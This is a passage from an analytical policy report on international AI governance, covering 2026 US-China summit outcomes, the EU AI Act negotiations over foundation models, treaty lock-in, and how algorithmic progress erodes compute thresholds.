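Accounts of the Washington summit conflict. Some outlets reported an agreement on AI safety. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) carried a news report that called the summit "short on breakthroughs" and noted that Beijing had not immediately commented on the American announcements. On the morning of the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, adding, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!"

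Official US and Chinese accounts of Xi's visit record the same two results on AI. The governments established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) includes China's list of outcomes.

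The two governments therefore agreed on little that was new. In May the leaders had already decided to hold a dialogue, and their officials had held the first round in New York. Only the joint decision to create an incident channel was new, as the channel had until then been an American proposal. Trump's post that morning is compatible with this, because neither the dialogue nor the channel changes what a developer in either country may do.

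The two governments do differ over what to call AI. The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for all AI, and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese list does not mention any such agreement and refers to "artificial intelligence" throughout, as Xinhua has continued to do. The list also records, separately from the eight outcomes, a plan for the two armed forces to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but that item does not mention AI.

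#### The incident channel

Bessent said in a November speech that the two governments were building a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious AI incidents, according to a Chinese-language report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). A week later, two days before the presidents met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

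Its usefulness will depend on those details. If a Chinese model broke into American systems by accident, a warning could stop Washington from mistaking the intrusion for an attack. But the warning would also reveal a failure by a Chinese company, and perhaps a weakness that American intelligence could exploit. Unless governments agree beforehand on what counts as an incident, they will be tempted to stay silent about the ones that matter most.

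The two governments have also started with an alert system, which Amodei would have put last, after small bans and ways to verify them. An alert system is the least demanding of these steps because it doesn't require anyone to stop anything. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University argued before the September summit that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, and that Trump and Xi needed only to make political room for one by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. The summit met that standard.

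#### Shenzhen, 18–19 November

The two presidents met on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, a yearly meeting of Pacific Rim leaders. The American and Chinese accounts of the meeting differ more than those from September.

- China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records one agreement, to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. That is a proposal by one leader, and the account gives no reply from Trump.
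- BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" and said that Trump had not gone into a definition of superintelligence.
- The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures, according to RIA Novosti.
- Bessent, also on 20 November, announced the understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI.

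Bessent described the military understanding in two ways in an interview quoted by AsiaOne. He first spoke of humans being involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version could rule out a drone that picks its own targets, while the second would allow thousands of them as long as a person had ordered the operation. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

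The understanding is plausible because it extends what Biden and Xi said about nuclear weapons and fits Xi's own words about human control, but China's published account does not confirm it. In February 2026, the United States and China had also declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, though 35 of the 85 countries attending accepted it. The best-supported reading is that the presidents agreed orally on a principle, and perhaps on further talks, but adopted no text on AI.

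The agreements that Trump and Xi announced with President Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November concerned energy and nuclear risks (Scripps News, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China*). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

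### Has President Trump's position moved?

Veto player theory usually treats positions as fixed, at least while a negotiation lasts. Trump is probably the least willing of the American veto players, so a change in his position would matter more than a change in anyone else's in Washington. His statements over ten weeks allow a rough test of whether his position is fixed.

On 14 September Trump called the fear that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). On 22 September he told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and two days later he said he wanted to leave things as they were. On 4 October he set up a task force on AI under his director of national intelligence. By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters 2026,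 *Trump says AI risks can be managed*).

Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reported that on the day Trump met Xi, he told Pacific leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He specifically opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A day later he announced the joint safety measures with Xi.

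Trump's tone and his willingness to deal directly with China changed a good deal, but he still opposed binding rules and global forums. Part of the apparent shift may be an illusion, because his Treasury Secretary was proposing the incident channel in the same week that Trump denounced global control. Roytburg concluded that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy did not fully match. Judging the United States by Trump's speeches alone, an analyst would have wrongly predicted no agreement in September.

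Trump's remark about guardrails is the most useful one for the theory because it made his acceptance depend on China's position. He might accept a limit that bound both countries even though he would reject the same limit on American companies alone. A single ideal point on a scale of strictness cannot represent that preference. The model would need a second dimension for how far China is bound, and on that dimension the United States may be more flexible than its record on domestic regulation implies. Counting vetoes also leaves out whether Trump would believe a Chinese promise.

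Small shifts in position could also matter more than they seem to. If Trump moved from 0 to 0.5 on the ten-point scale, deals up to 1 would become possible. That would allow roughly an incident channel and a principle about military decisions.

### Are the broadest forums also the shallowest?

Underdal's law suggests that the main governments should be far apart, since a larger group is more likely to include a very reluctant member. The record since 2023 only partly supports this.

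| Forum | Participants | Whose consent it needed | What it requires of governments | Who refused or was absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Dialogue | 193 | A majority | Nothing beyond attending and reading reports | US voted against the panel's members |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Nearly 130 | Every party | Two more years of drafting | Nobody |
| New Delhi declaration | 86 | Each signatory, for itself | Nothing binding | No leading AI power |
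| Paris statement | About 60 | Each signatory, for itself | Nothing binding | US and UK |
| Council of Europe convention | 57 states and the EU as negotiators | Five ratifications | Binding duties with wide exemptions | China |
| Bletchley declaration | 28 and the EU | Each signatory, for itself | To keep meeting | No leading AI power |
| Seoul statement | 27 and the EU | Each signatory, for itself | To work on risk thresholds | China |
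| US-China talks | 2 | Both | To talk and to set up a channel | Everyone else |

The broadest forums have produced shallow agreements. The most demanding text, the Council of Europe's, came from a middle-sized group of mostly European democracies without China. But the smallest forum, with two governments, has agreed to little more than the largest, with 86, so depth seems to depend less on the number of participants than on who they are, and above all on whether the United States and China take part. In the theory's terms, once both do, the other members are mostly absorbed on the question of limits, meaning that they add little further constraint on what can be agreed.

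A weak text can also attract a broad forum, just as easily as the reverse. New Delhi drew more signatories than Paris partly because its text gave nobody a reason to refuse. Eight cases are too few to separate the two effects, especially since the same few governments appear in most of them.

Leaving out the least willing government does not by itself produce deeper commitments. In Paris, a small test of this, the signatories did not write a stronger text after the United States refused to sign, and many of them had little interest in limiting frontier models to begin with. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization also has no American member, and it aims to spread AI rather than restrain it. For commitments to deepen, the remaining governments must want limits and must include those with frontier developers.

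The 21 leaders who want mandatory testing have so far only called for it. Among the governments covered here, only those of the EU have accepted binding duties for frontier developers, through a law that could pass by qualified majority.

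## What happened when the EU negotiated rules for foundation models?

The EU's duties for frontier developers come from its AI Act, which took almost three years to negotiate. The hardest part concerned foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for these models, and negotiators for the European Parliament feared that the whole law would fail. The two sides reached a deal within weeks. Because the EU's voting rules are public and the main actors stated their positions openly, observers can see who could block what more easily than in any treaty talks on AI so far.

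### From no rules to two rival texts

The AI Act began with the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), published on 21 April. The Commission, the EU's executive, sorted specific uses of AI into four levels of risk and proposed stricter rules for riskier uses. It included no separate rules for models that could serve many purposes. Kutterer (2024) explains in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* that officials were thinking of narrow models, such as ones that classify images. Developers of these models would only have had to cooperate with the companies that used them in high-risk products.

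The member governments then worked on the text in the Council, where the presidency passes to a different country every six months. Slovenia's presidency explicitly excluded general-purpose AI in late 2021. France's presidency brought it back in 2022 and gave it its own section. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) records that the governments did so unanimously.

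The governments could agree because they postponed the difficult part. *Council of EU* (2022) would apply some requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI, but the Commission would decide how in a later implementing act, a detailed rule that it adopts under an existing law. Kutterer thinks this avoided a clash between governments whose views were already diverging. Developers could escape the duties by forbidding high-risk uses in their terms of service.

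Parliament was slower, so it had time to respond to ChatGPT. In March 2023 its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Some conservative members objected that this would cover many harmless activities. Parliament settled on separate duties for foundation models and adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions.

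Under the European Parliament's text, every developer of a foundation model would have to identify and reduce any foreseeable harm from the model to people's health, safety or rights, the environment, democracy or the rule of law, and would have to involve independent experts. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* explains that developers would also have to list each model in an EU database before releasing it. Makers of generative models would have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

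### The three-state paper

Parliament, the Council and the Commission next met in trilogues, closed meetings to negotiate a common text. By October 2023 they were discussing a tiered approach, with the heaviest duties for the strongest models. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, describes a proposed top tier of "very capable foundation models" that outside auditors would check regularly. Spain, which held the Council presidency, backed the tiers.

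At a technical meeting on 10 November, several large countries, including France and Germany, asked the others to drop the approach. Parliament's representatives walked out together because Spain no longer had a clear mandate to negotiate, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Kai Zenner, an adviser to one of the German members, later said he would have put the law's chances that day at "maybe 0% or 10%" (IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*).

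France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper on 18 November. Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) reported that they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and opposed "un-tested norms". They thought the danger lay in how people used AI, and that the law should cover uses rather than the technology. Under their proposal, developers would publish basic technical information about each model, including its intended uses and the results of tests for bias. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* adds that companies would face sanctions only after repeated breaches.

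The phrase "mandatory self-regulation" left unclear how much a company would have to do. Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023) described the commitments as voluntary but binding on any provider, large or small, that signed up to them. The three governments argued that a code covering only large, mostly American providers could end up hurting smaller European ones, because customers might trust those smaller providers less.

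Agence Europe called the paper a U-turn. All three governments had supported the Council's position eleven months earlier, and France had introduced the section on general-purpose AI. In the meantime, France and Germany had each gained a company that hoped to compete with OpenAI.

Mistral AI, founded in Paris in spring 2023, had 22 employees but very good access to the French government. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been minister for digital affairs until 2022. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that company representatives had dinner with President Macron. In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including one with Chancellor Olaf Scholz. In its lobbying papers, Aleph Alpha argued for regulating applications but not models, and the German government made the same argument.

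On 19 November the Commission proposed a compromise with codes of practice for models that posed systemic risks. By 27 November Parliament's negotiators were now willing to accept codes of conduct, as long as developers also had some basic legal duties and models with systemic risk faced binding rules on testing and cybersecurity. The Spanish presidency replied that it would not go beyond codes of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Nine days before the next trilogue, Parliament and the presidency still disagreed on whether the strongest models needed any binding rules of their own.

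### Who could have blocked the law?

For most EU laws, Parliament and the Council must approve the same text. Parliament can usually do so by a majority of the votes cast. The Council decides by qualified majority, so it counts as one collective veto player. The Commission has no vote, but only it can propose the law, and it can withdraw a proposal, within limits, before the Council has acted on it. If the Commission objects to an amendment, the Council normally needs unanimity to pass it. The talks therefore had little chance of succeeding against the Commission's wishes.

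In the Council, a qualified majority needs at least 55% of the member states (15 of the 27), with at least 65% of the EU's population. States with more than 35% of the population can therefore block a law, but only if there are at least four of them. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

Governments added the four-state condition in 2004 to stop three large countries from blocking decisions by themselves (Tsebelis 2005, *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCs*). They wrote it into a constitution for Europe that never took effect, and later into the Lisbon Treaty.

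France, Germany and Italy were the case it was meant for. In 2023 Germany had about 84 million people, France 68 million and Italy 59 million, out of 448 million in the EU.

| Governments that vote no or abstain | Number of states | Share of population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France | 2 | 34% | Law passes |
| Germany, France, Italy | 3 | 47% | Law passes |
| Germany, France, Italy, Malta | 4 | 47% | Blocked |
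| France, Italy, Austria, Hungary | 4 | 32% | Law passes |
| France, Italy, Poland, Hungary | 4 | 39% | Blocked |

If only the three objectors had voted against the law, it would have passed with the support of 24 states and 53% of the population. But if any other state had abstained, even Malta, which has about 0.1% of the EU's population, the law would have failed. Opposition from the three largest states would therefore have given every other government a veto, which the voting rule was designed to prevent.

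Binding rules on foundation models were likely to be blocked. On 21 November Table.Media expected no qualified majority for them. The Council also prefers not to outvote its largest members on a major law, even when it can. By the end of the month the presidency had adopted the objectors' position in the talks with Parliament, without any vote.

Tsebelis estimated in 2005 how much the voting rule matters by counting the combinations of governments that could pass a law. For an EU of 25 members, about 10% of the possible combinations met the new rule, compared with 3.6% under the old one. He warned that the count leaves out what governments want, which mattered in the crisis of November 2023. The voting rule was the same as in 2022, when the Council adopted its position unanimously, but three governments' preferences had changed.

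### The deal of December 2023

The last trilogue began at 3 pm on Wednesday 6 December. Negotiators settled the rules for foundation models within the first 22 hours, broke off on Thursday afternoon and met again on Friday morning. They announced a provisional deal on the whole law shortly before midnight on 8 December, according to Agence Europe.

The deal divides general-purpose AI models, the legal term for foundation models, into two tiers. Every developer must document how it trained and tested its model, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

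The heavier tier covers models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come from the most advanced capabilities and could harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. Developers of these models must also evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

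#### Where the 10²⁵ threshold came from

Negotiators needed a way to tell which models belonged in the more strictly regulated tier before anyone had measured the risks. Kutterer writes that the idea of using training compute came up late in the debate. In July 2023, a prominent paper on frontier AI regulation had suggested a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP as a simple example. Negotiators in the trilogues considered thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ FLOP and chose 10²⁵.

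The Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP decided which companies the heavier duties would affect. OpenAI trained its main 2020 model, GPT-3, with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so a threshold of 10²¹ would have covered almost every serious language model. A threshold of 10²⁶ would probably have covered none at the time. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the only model above 10²⁵ in early 2024 was OpenAI's GPT-4. Mistral and Aleph Alpha fell below the threshold, but the Act does not mention either company and could cover their later models.

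Exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that a model above it poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it because of its capabilities or number of users. Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware.

Kutterer doubts that the threshold measures the right thing. Smaller models with better training data were already outperforming larger ones in 2023. Developers had also found most of GPT-4's known risks in its smaller predecessors. The law limits systemic risks to those specific to the most advanced models, so a danger that many ordinary models share might not count, however widespread it became.

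#### What the negotiators left for later

The law leaves the details of what counts as an adequate evaluation or risk assessment to a code of practice, which a new AI Office within the Commission would help to draw up. Until the EU has formal technical standards, developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the law. Those that do not follow it must satisfy the Commission in some other way.

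The three governments got their codes, but as a way to meet legal duties and not as a substitute for them. Leaving the detail open also made agreement easier, as it had in 2022, because each side could hope that the code would favour it. Tsebelis argues that officials and judges gain power when legislators find it hard to act, because legislators can then seldom overrule their interpretation of a law. If he is right, the compromise shifted part of the dispute from a council of governments to the AI Office.

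#### The endorsement

The deal still needed formal approval, and the objectors could have reopened it. Germany announced its support at the end of January 2024, after disagreements within its coalition government. France was among the last to agree. On 2 February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 member states endorsed the text.

Once Germany had decided, a block was much harder to organise. France and Italy together had 28% of the EU's population, so they needed at least two more states with about 7% between them. Poland and one other country would have been enough, for example, but a single small state no longer was. The unanimous vote does not show that every government liked the law, because a government that expects to lose has little to gain from voting no, especially if it wants influence over the code of practice.

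Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council adopted it on 21 May. Smuha records in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that it entered into force on 1 August.

### What each side gave up

Comparing the successive texts shows how far the deal was from each side's position.

| Text | Duties for all foundation models | Extra duties for the strongest | Outside checks before release |
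|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Cooperation with companies that use them | None | None |
| Council position, December 2022 | Some high-risk rules, with details to follow | None | None specific to models |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Reduce a wide range of risks, register each model | None by strength, though generative models had extra duties | Independent experts take part |
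| Spanish presidency, autumn 2023 | Lighter duties | Stricter rules for high-impact models | External audits |
| Three-state paper, November 2023 | A code of conduct, with no sanctions at first | None | None |
| Deal, December 2023 | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | None required |

The transparency duties were the easiest part to agree on. On 1 December 2023, Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre that studies foundation models, pointed out that Parliament, the Spanish presidency and the three objectors had all made transparency the focus of their proposals. Transparency rules were therefore already inside the winset, but it was unclear whether binding duties for the strongest models were too.

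Tiers made such duties easier to accept. Suppose strictness runs from 0 to 10 and no rules exist yet. The objectors want 1 for ordinary models and 3 for the strongest, while Parliament wants 3 and 8. If one rule had to cover all models, the objectors would accept nothing stricter than 4. With separate tiers, they would accept 1 for ordinary models and 6 for the strongest, which Parliament would prefer to 4 for all models.

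These numbers are invented, but Parliament's offer of 27 November followed the same pattern, with few requirements for ordinary models and binding rules for the strongest. The objectors' preferences are less certain. They had opposed binding rules even for the strongest models and argued that small developers should not get easier terms. But a government that mainly wanted to protect Mistral or Aleph Alpha had much less reason to resist a tier that did not affect those companies.

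Observers disagreed about who had won. Agence Europe concluded that Parliament's approach had prevailed on foundation models, since binding rules survived. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the three governments had largely succeeded, since most of the duties Parliament had proposed in June were gone. Each was right about the part it compared. The strongest models became subject to legal duties that the three governments had rejected outright, but ordinary models no longer had to meet the broad duty to reduce risks, and developers did not have to register models or bring in independent experts. The deal also left out the external audits Spain had proposed.

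The loss of the audits may matter most for safety. Developers evaluate their own models and report the results, and the AI Office can step in if it has doubts. An outside auditor with access to a model before release would have been harder to mislead.

### Did lobbying, the deadline or a trade decide it?

Vetoes explain why Parliament had to compromise, and lobbying plausibly explains why three governments changed their minds. O had called for more regulation in 2022, when he was a minister. By the following summer he was advising Mistral, and he helped to organise a letter from 150 European companies warning that the AI Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. Stanislas Polu, founder of the French AI company Dust, said that within a week of having dinner with Macron he heard an official announcement based on his suggestions.

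Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, also found that 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. That figure measures access, not influence. Even a neutral process would include some of these meetings, because developers have information that officials need.

The largest companies did not get the deal they wanted. In October 2023 Google asked negotiators to reject the proposed tier for "general purpose systems at scale" and warned that thresholds might be poor measures of risk (*Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, 2023). The deal included both a top tier and a threshold. Microsoft wanted the law to cover only the most capable models, but the deal also imposed duties on the rest. Neither company faces external audits, which both would have disliked.

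The European start-ups had more reason to be satisfied. Mistral's director, Arthur Mensch, called the final law "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, said it was fine. But not all of European industry had asked for the three governments' approach. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, wanted requirements for foundation models, presumably because its members build products on other companies' models and need to know what is in them.

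Lobbying by these start-ups cannot alone explain the governments' disagreement, which began earlier. The Council had already avoided the question in 2022, before Mistral existed, and the Commission's original proposal regulated uses rather than models. The start-ups probably made Paris and Berlin much more reluctant than they already were. If so, lobbying shifted the positions of governments that already had influence because of the voting rule.

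The deadline affected the timing more clearly than the content. European elections were due in June 2024, and Parliament's last session before them ended on 25 April. Lawyers and translators needed several months to finish a text of this length, so December 2023 was close to the last practical date to reach a deal. A new Parliament could have resumed the talks, but with different members and perhaps different priorities.

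Parliament kept binding duties for the strongest foundation models, although time pressure alone should have led it to accept codes of conduct. A deadline usually hurts the side that wants a deal more, and Parliament appeared to want rules for foundation models more than the Council did. But the governments also had reasons to avoid failure. Without an EU law, member states could have passed different national laws, and European start-ups would have had to follow each of them.

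The objecting governments may have accepted a binding tier because they could also gain from other parts of the Act. In June 2023 Parliament voted for a complete ban on real-time biometric identification in public places, such as live facial recognition by the police. France led the governments that wanted a broad exemption for national security, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*.

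The governments got most of what they wanted on the second day of talks. With prior authorisation, police may use live biometric identification to prevent terrorist attacks or to find victims and people suspected of certain serious crimes. The law does not cover military or defence uses. Agence Europe described this part as a victory for the Council, and had credited Parliament with the result on foundation models.

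That looks like the kind of trade across issues that Ganghof described. There is no public record of an explicit exchange, and the negotiators had settled foundation models the day before. But nothing was final until they agreed on the whole law, so each side could keep its earlier concession in mind. Separate compromises on each issue could also have produced the same result.

### Why the EU is an easy case

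The United States and China could not copy this process. In a treaty between them, each government would have a veto, as each member state did when the Council decided by unanimity. France, Germany and Italy had a reason to negotiate because they knew that a law might pass without their support. A government that is reluctant to join a treaty can stay out, and the treaty would then not restrict the models its companies train.

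EU governments also already share institutions. The Commission drafts the law and proposes compromises, and the presidency has to keep the talks going. Once the law exists, the Commission can fine developers directly, and the Court of Justice can fine governments that fail to apply EU law. American and Chinese negotiators have no neutral body to propose a compromise text, and each country would find it hard to trust what the other reported about its own developers.

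EU members also bargain with one another constantly, so a government that gives way on AI this year can expect some concessions on farming or energy next year. The United States and China can link AI to tariffs or chips, but they have no court to enforce the bargain and few reasons to expect the other's next leader to honour it.

The EU excluded military and national security uses, the most sensitive subject, from its rules. The law also doesn't cap training compute. Developers must assess and reduce the risks of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but they may still build it. No member state therefore had to worry that another would gain a military advantage by secretly training a forbidden model. Agreement on a cap would have been considerably harder, even among allies.

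The heavier duties also fell mostly on companies outside the EU. When the Act passed, the only model known to exceed the threshold was American, so most EU governments could support strict rules with little burden on their own industries. Resistance came mainly from countries with national developers to protect or industrial ambitions in AI. In talks between the United States and China, both governments would have national developers to protect, and those companies would be far larger than Mistral.

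## When do agreed rules become outdated and impossible to change?

The vetoes that make a treaty hard to conclude also make it hard to change. Once a treaty is in force, its terms are the status quo, and a government that likes them can refuse to replace them. Lock-in occurs when most parties consider a rule outdated but a veto player blocks its replacement. Limits on frontier AI would be especially prone to lock-in, because a limit on training compute weakens over time unless governments update it.

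### How a rule gets stuck

The three parties from the earlier example had ideal points of 3, 4 and 7 on a scale of strictness, with a status quo of 1. If they adopt a rule at 4, all three are better off than before, but they can no longer agree to change it. The party at 3 would reject a stricter rule, and the parties at 4 and 7 would reject a looser one.

Now suppose AI becomes more dangerous and all three parties want rules three points stricter, at 6, 7 and 10. The party at 6 prefers anything between 4 and 8 to the existing rule at 4, and so do the others, so they can raise the rule to anything below 8 even though each has a veto.

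If only the last two parties move to 7 and 10, the party at 3 blocks any increase. It may doubt the evidence, or its companies may do well under the existing limit. If a two-thirds majority could amend the treaty, the other two could raise the rule to anything below 10.

Where the rule starts also matters. A rule at 4 is one point above the most lenient party's ideal point and three points below the strictest party's. If all three parties' ideal points shift equally, the parties can tighten the rule after a rise of more than one point, but can loosen it only after a fall of more than three. The least willing party tends to limit how strict a first agreement is, so early AI limits would probably be easier to tighten than to relax if governments' views shifted together.

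A frustrated majority could threaten to leave. If the treaty collapsed and the status quo returned to 1, the party at 3 would be worse off than under any rule between 1 and 5, so it should accept an increase up to 5. But the parties at 7 and 10 would each lose three points from a collapse, while the party at 3 would lose only one, so the party at 3 might not believe the threat. The threat is more convincing from a government that wants looser rules, because it would get them by leaving.

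The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. In 1974 both governments agreed to cut the number of permitted sites from two each to one, and the change took effect in 1976. By the late 1990s the United States wanted to loosen the treaty so that it could build a national missile defence, but Russia refused. Russia could block changes to the treaty but could not stop the United States from withdrawing, which it did in June 2002 after giving six months' notice. President Bush argued that the treaty hindered defence against terrorists and rogue states, as Finke notes.

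The 1961 UN drugs convention requires its members to abolish coca chewing, a traditional practice in the Andes. In 2009 Bolivia proposed deleting that requirement, but the United States, the United Kingdom and more than a dozen other governments objected. Bolivia withdrew from the convention and rejoined in 2013 with a reservation that exempted it from the requirement. Other members could tolerate one exemption for coca, but a compute cap that exempted a leading AI developer would not achieve much.

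Lock-in can also preserve a limit that has become unnecessary. Finke warns that someone might spend money to keep an AI agreement in force even after safe development had become possible. That person could exploit the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the limit ended only after a period without AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep it could cause one. If it ended only once a particular state had joined a global AI project, that state could keep it in force by staying out. A country that had caught up with the leaders under the cap might have a reason to stay out.

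### The case for rules that are hard to change

Whether stability is good depends on what people think of the status quo. Tsebelis notes that political scientists tend to value governments that can adapt, while many economists value governments that cannot easily go back on their promises. He argues that a single institution cannot offer both, so its designers have to choose.

An AI treaty needs credible promises because a government that accepted a cap would give up its next generation of models at once, in return for an assurance that its rivals would do the same for years. If a rival could easily get the cap lifted, that assurance would be worth little. Companies that expected governments to lift the cap within a year would also build larger data centres to be ready, which would add to the pressure to lift it.

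Rigid rules can also make it safer for a reluctant government to join. Suppose the party at 3 is considering a treaty with a rule at 4 that a two-thirds majority can amend. The rule is one point closer to its ideal point than having no treaty. But if the others later outvote it and raise the rule to 7, the rule will be two points further away than having no treaty. If the party cannot leave, joining makes sense only if it thinks the chance of this is below one in three. A veto over amendments would remove that risk. Allowing majority amendment to avoid lock-in could therefore stop the treaty from being agreed.

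This argument is weaker for treaties than for constitutions, because governments can leave treaties. Finke's proposal would let them leave with four months' notice. Even if such an agreement were hard to amend, each party could rely on the others' promises only as long as they were willing to stay.

Rigidity also does less harm when a rule describes a purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, so it covers poisons invented later. Most proposed AI limits are instead numbers, and their effect changes with the technology.

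### How a compute threshold erodes

If better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a model trained with *T* FLOP is as capable as one that originally needed *T* × *gᵗ*. A threshold fixed at *T* therefore allows stronger models every year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated *g* by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. To separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family differ in size but share the same algorithms and data. They credited the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

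That figure is very uncertain. The two older Llama families gave estimates of four and five, while the newest gave 20, which the researchers distrusted but had no strong reason to exclude. Their full range runs from one, meaning no progress, to 50. Their central estimate rose to nine when they looked only at the models with the best algorithms at each date.

Other estimates are mostly lower. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, an earlier study, found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six for the yearly factor. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts the total gain over a decade at about 3,360-fold, an average factor of 2.3 a year, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold.

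| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a threshold to lose a factor of ten | FLOP needed after three years to match a 10²⁵ FLOP model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.3-fold | 34 months | 9 × 10²³ |
| Epoch AI | 2.8-fold | 27 months | 4 × 10²³ |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6-fold | 15 months | 5 × 10²² |
| Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | 9-fold | 13 months | 1 × 10²² |

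Even at the slowest rate, the compute needed to reach the capability a threshold was meant to capture would fall tenfold in under three years. At the central rate of Ho and colleagues, it would fall that much in 15 months, the time the Montreal Protocol took to enter into force. A December 2025 forum post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, gives a much higher figure for how fast the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls, though one commenter thought it an overestimate. If it were right, the tenfold fall would take about seven months.

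These averages may hide sudden jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to the transformer, the architecture most language models now use. It also found that gains depend on scale, and that very small training runs saw only about a 20-fold improvement over the decade. If progress comes in jumps, a yearly review could find nothing to change for several years and then be months late when a change was needed.

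The estimates may also be out of date. OpenAI recently published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models since 2022. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it does so. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs may explain part of the acceleration. If better algorithms explain much of it, the rates in the table are too low for 2026.

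A compute cap would still slow development. Ho and colleagues estimate that with compute held fixed, better methods would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year on their scale, compared with 0.55 at the frontier without a cap. A cap would therefore cut the current rate of progress by a little under half, although their estimates for progress at fixed compute range widely, from 0.1 to 0.5.

#### Who gains from erosion

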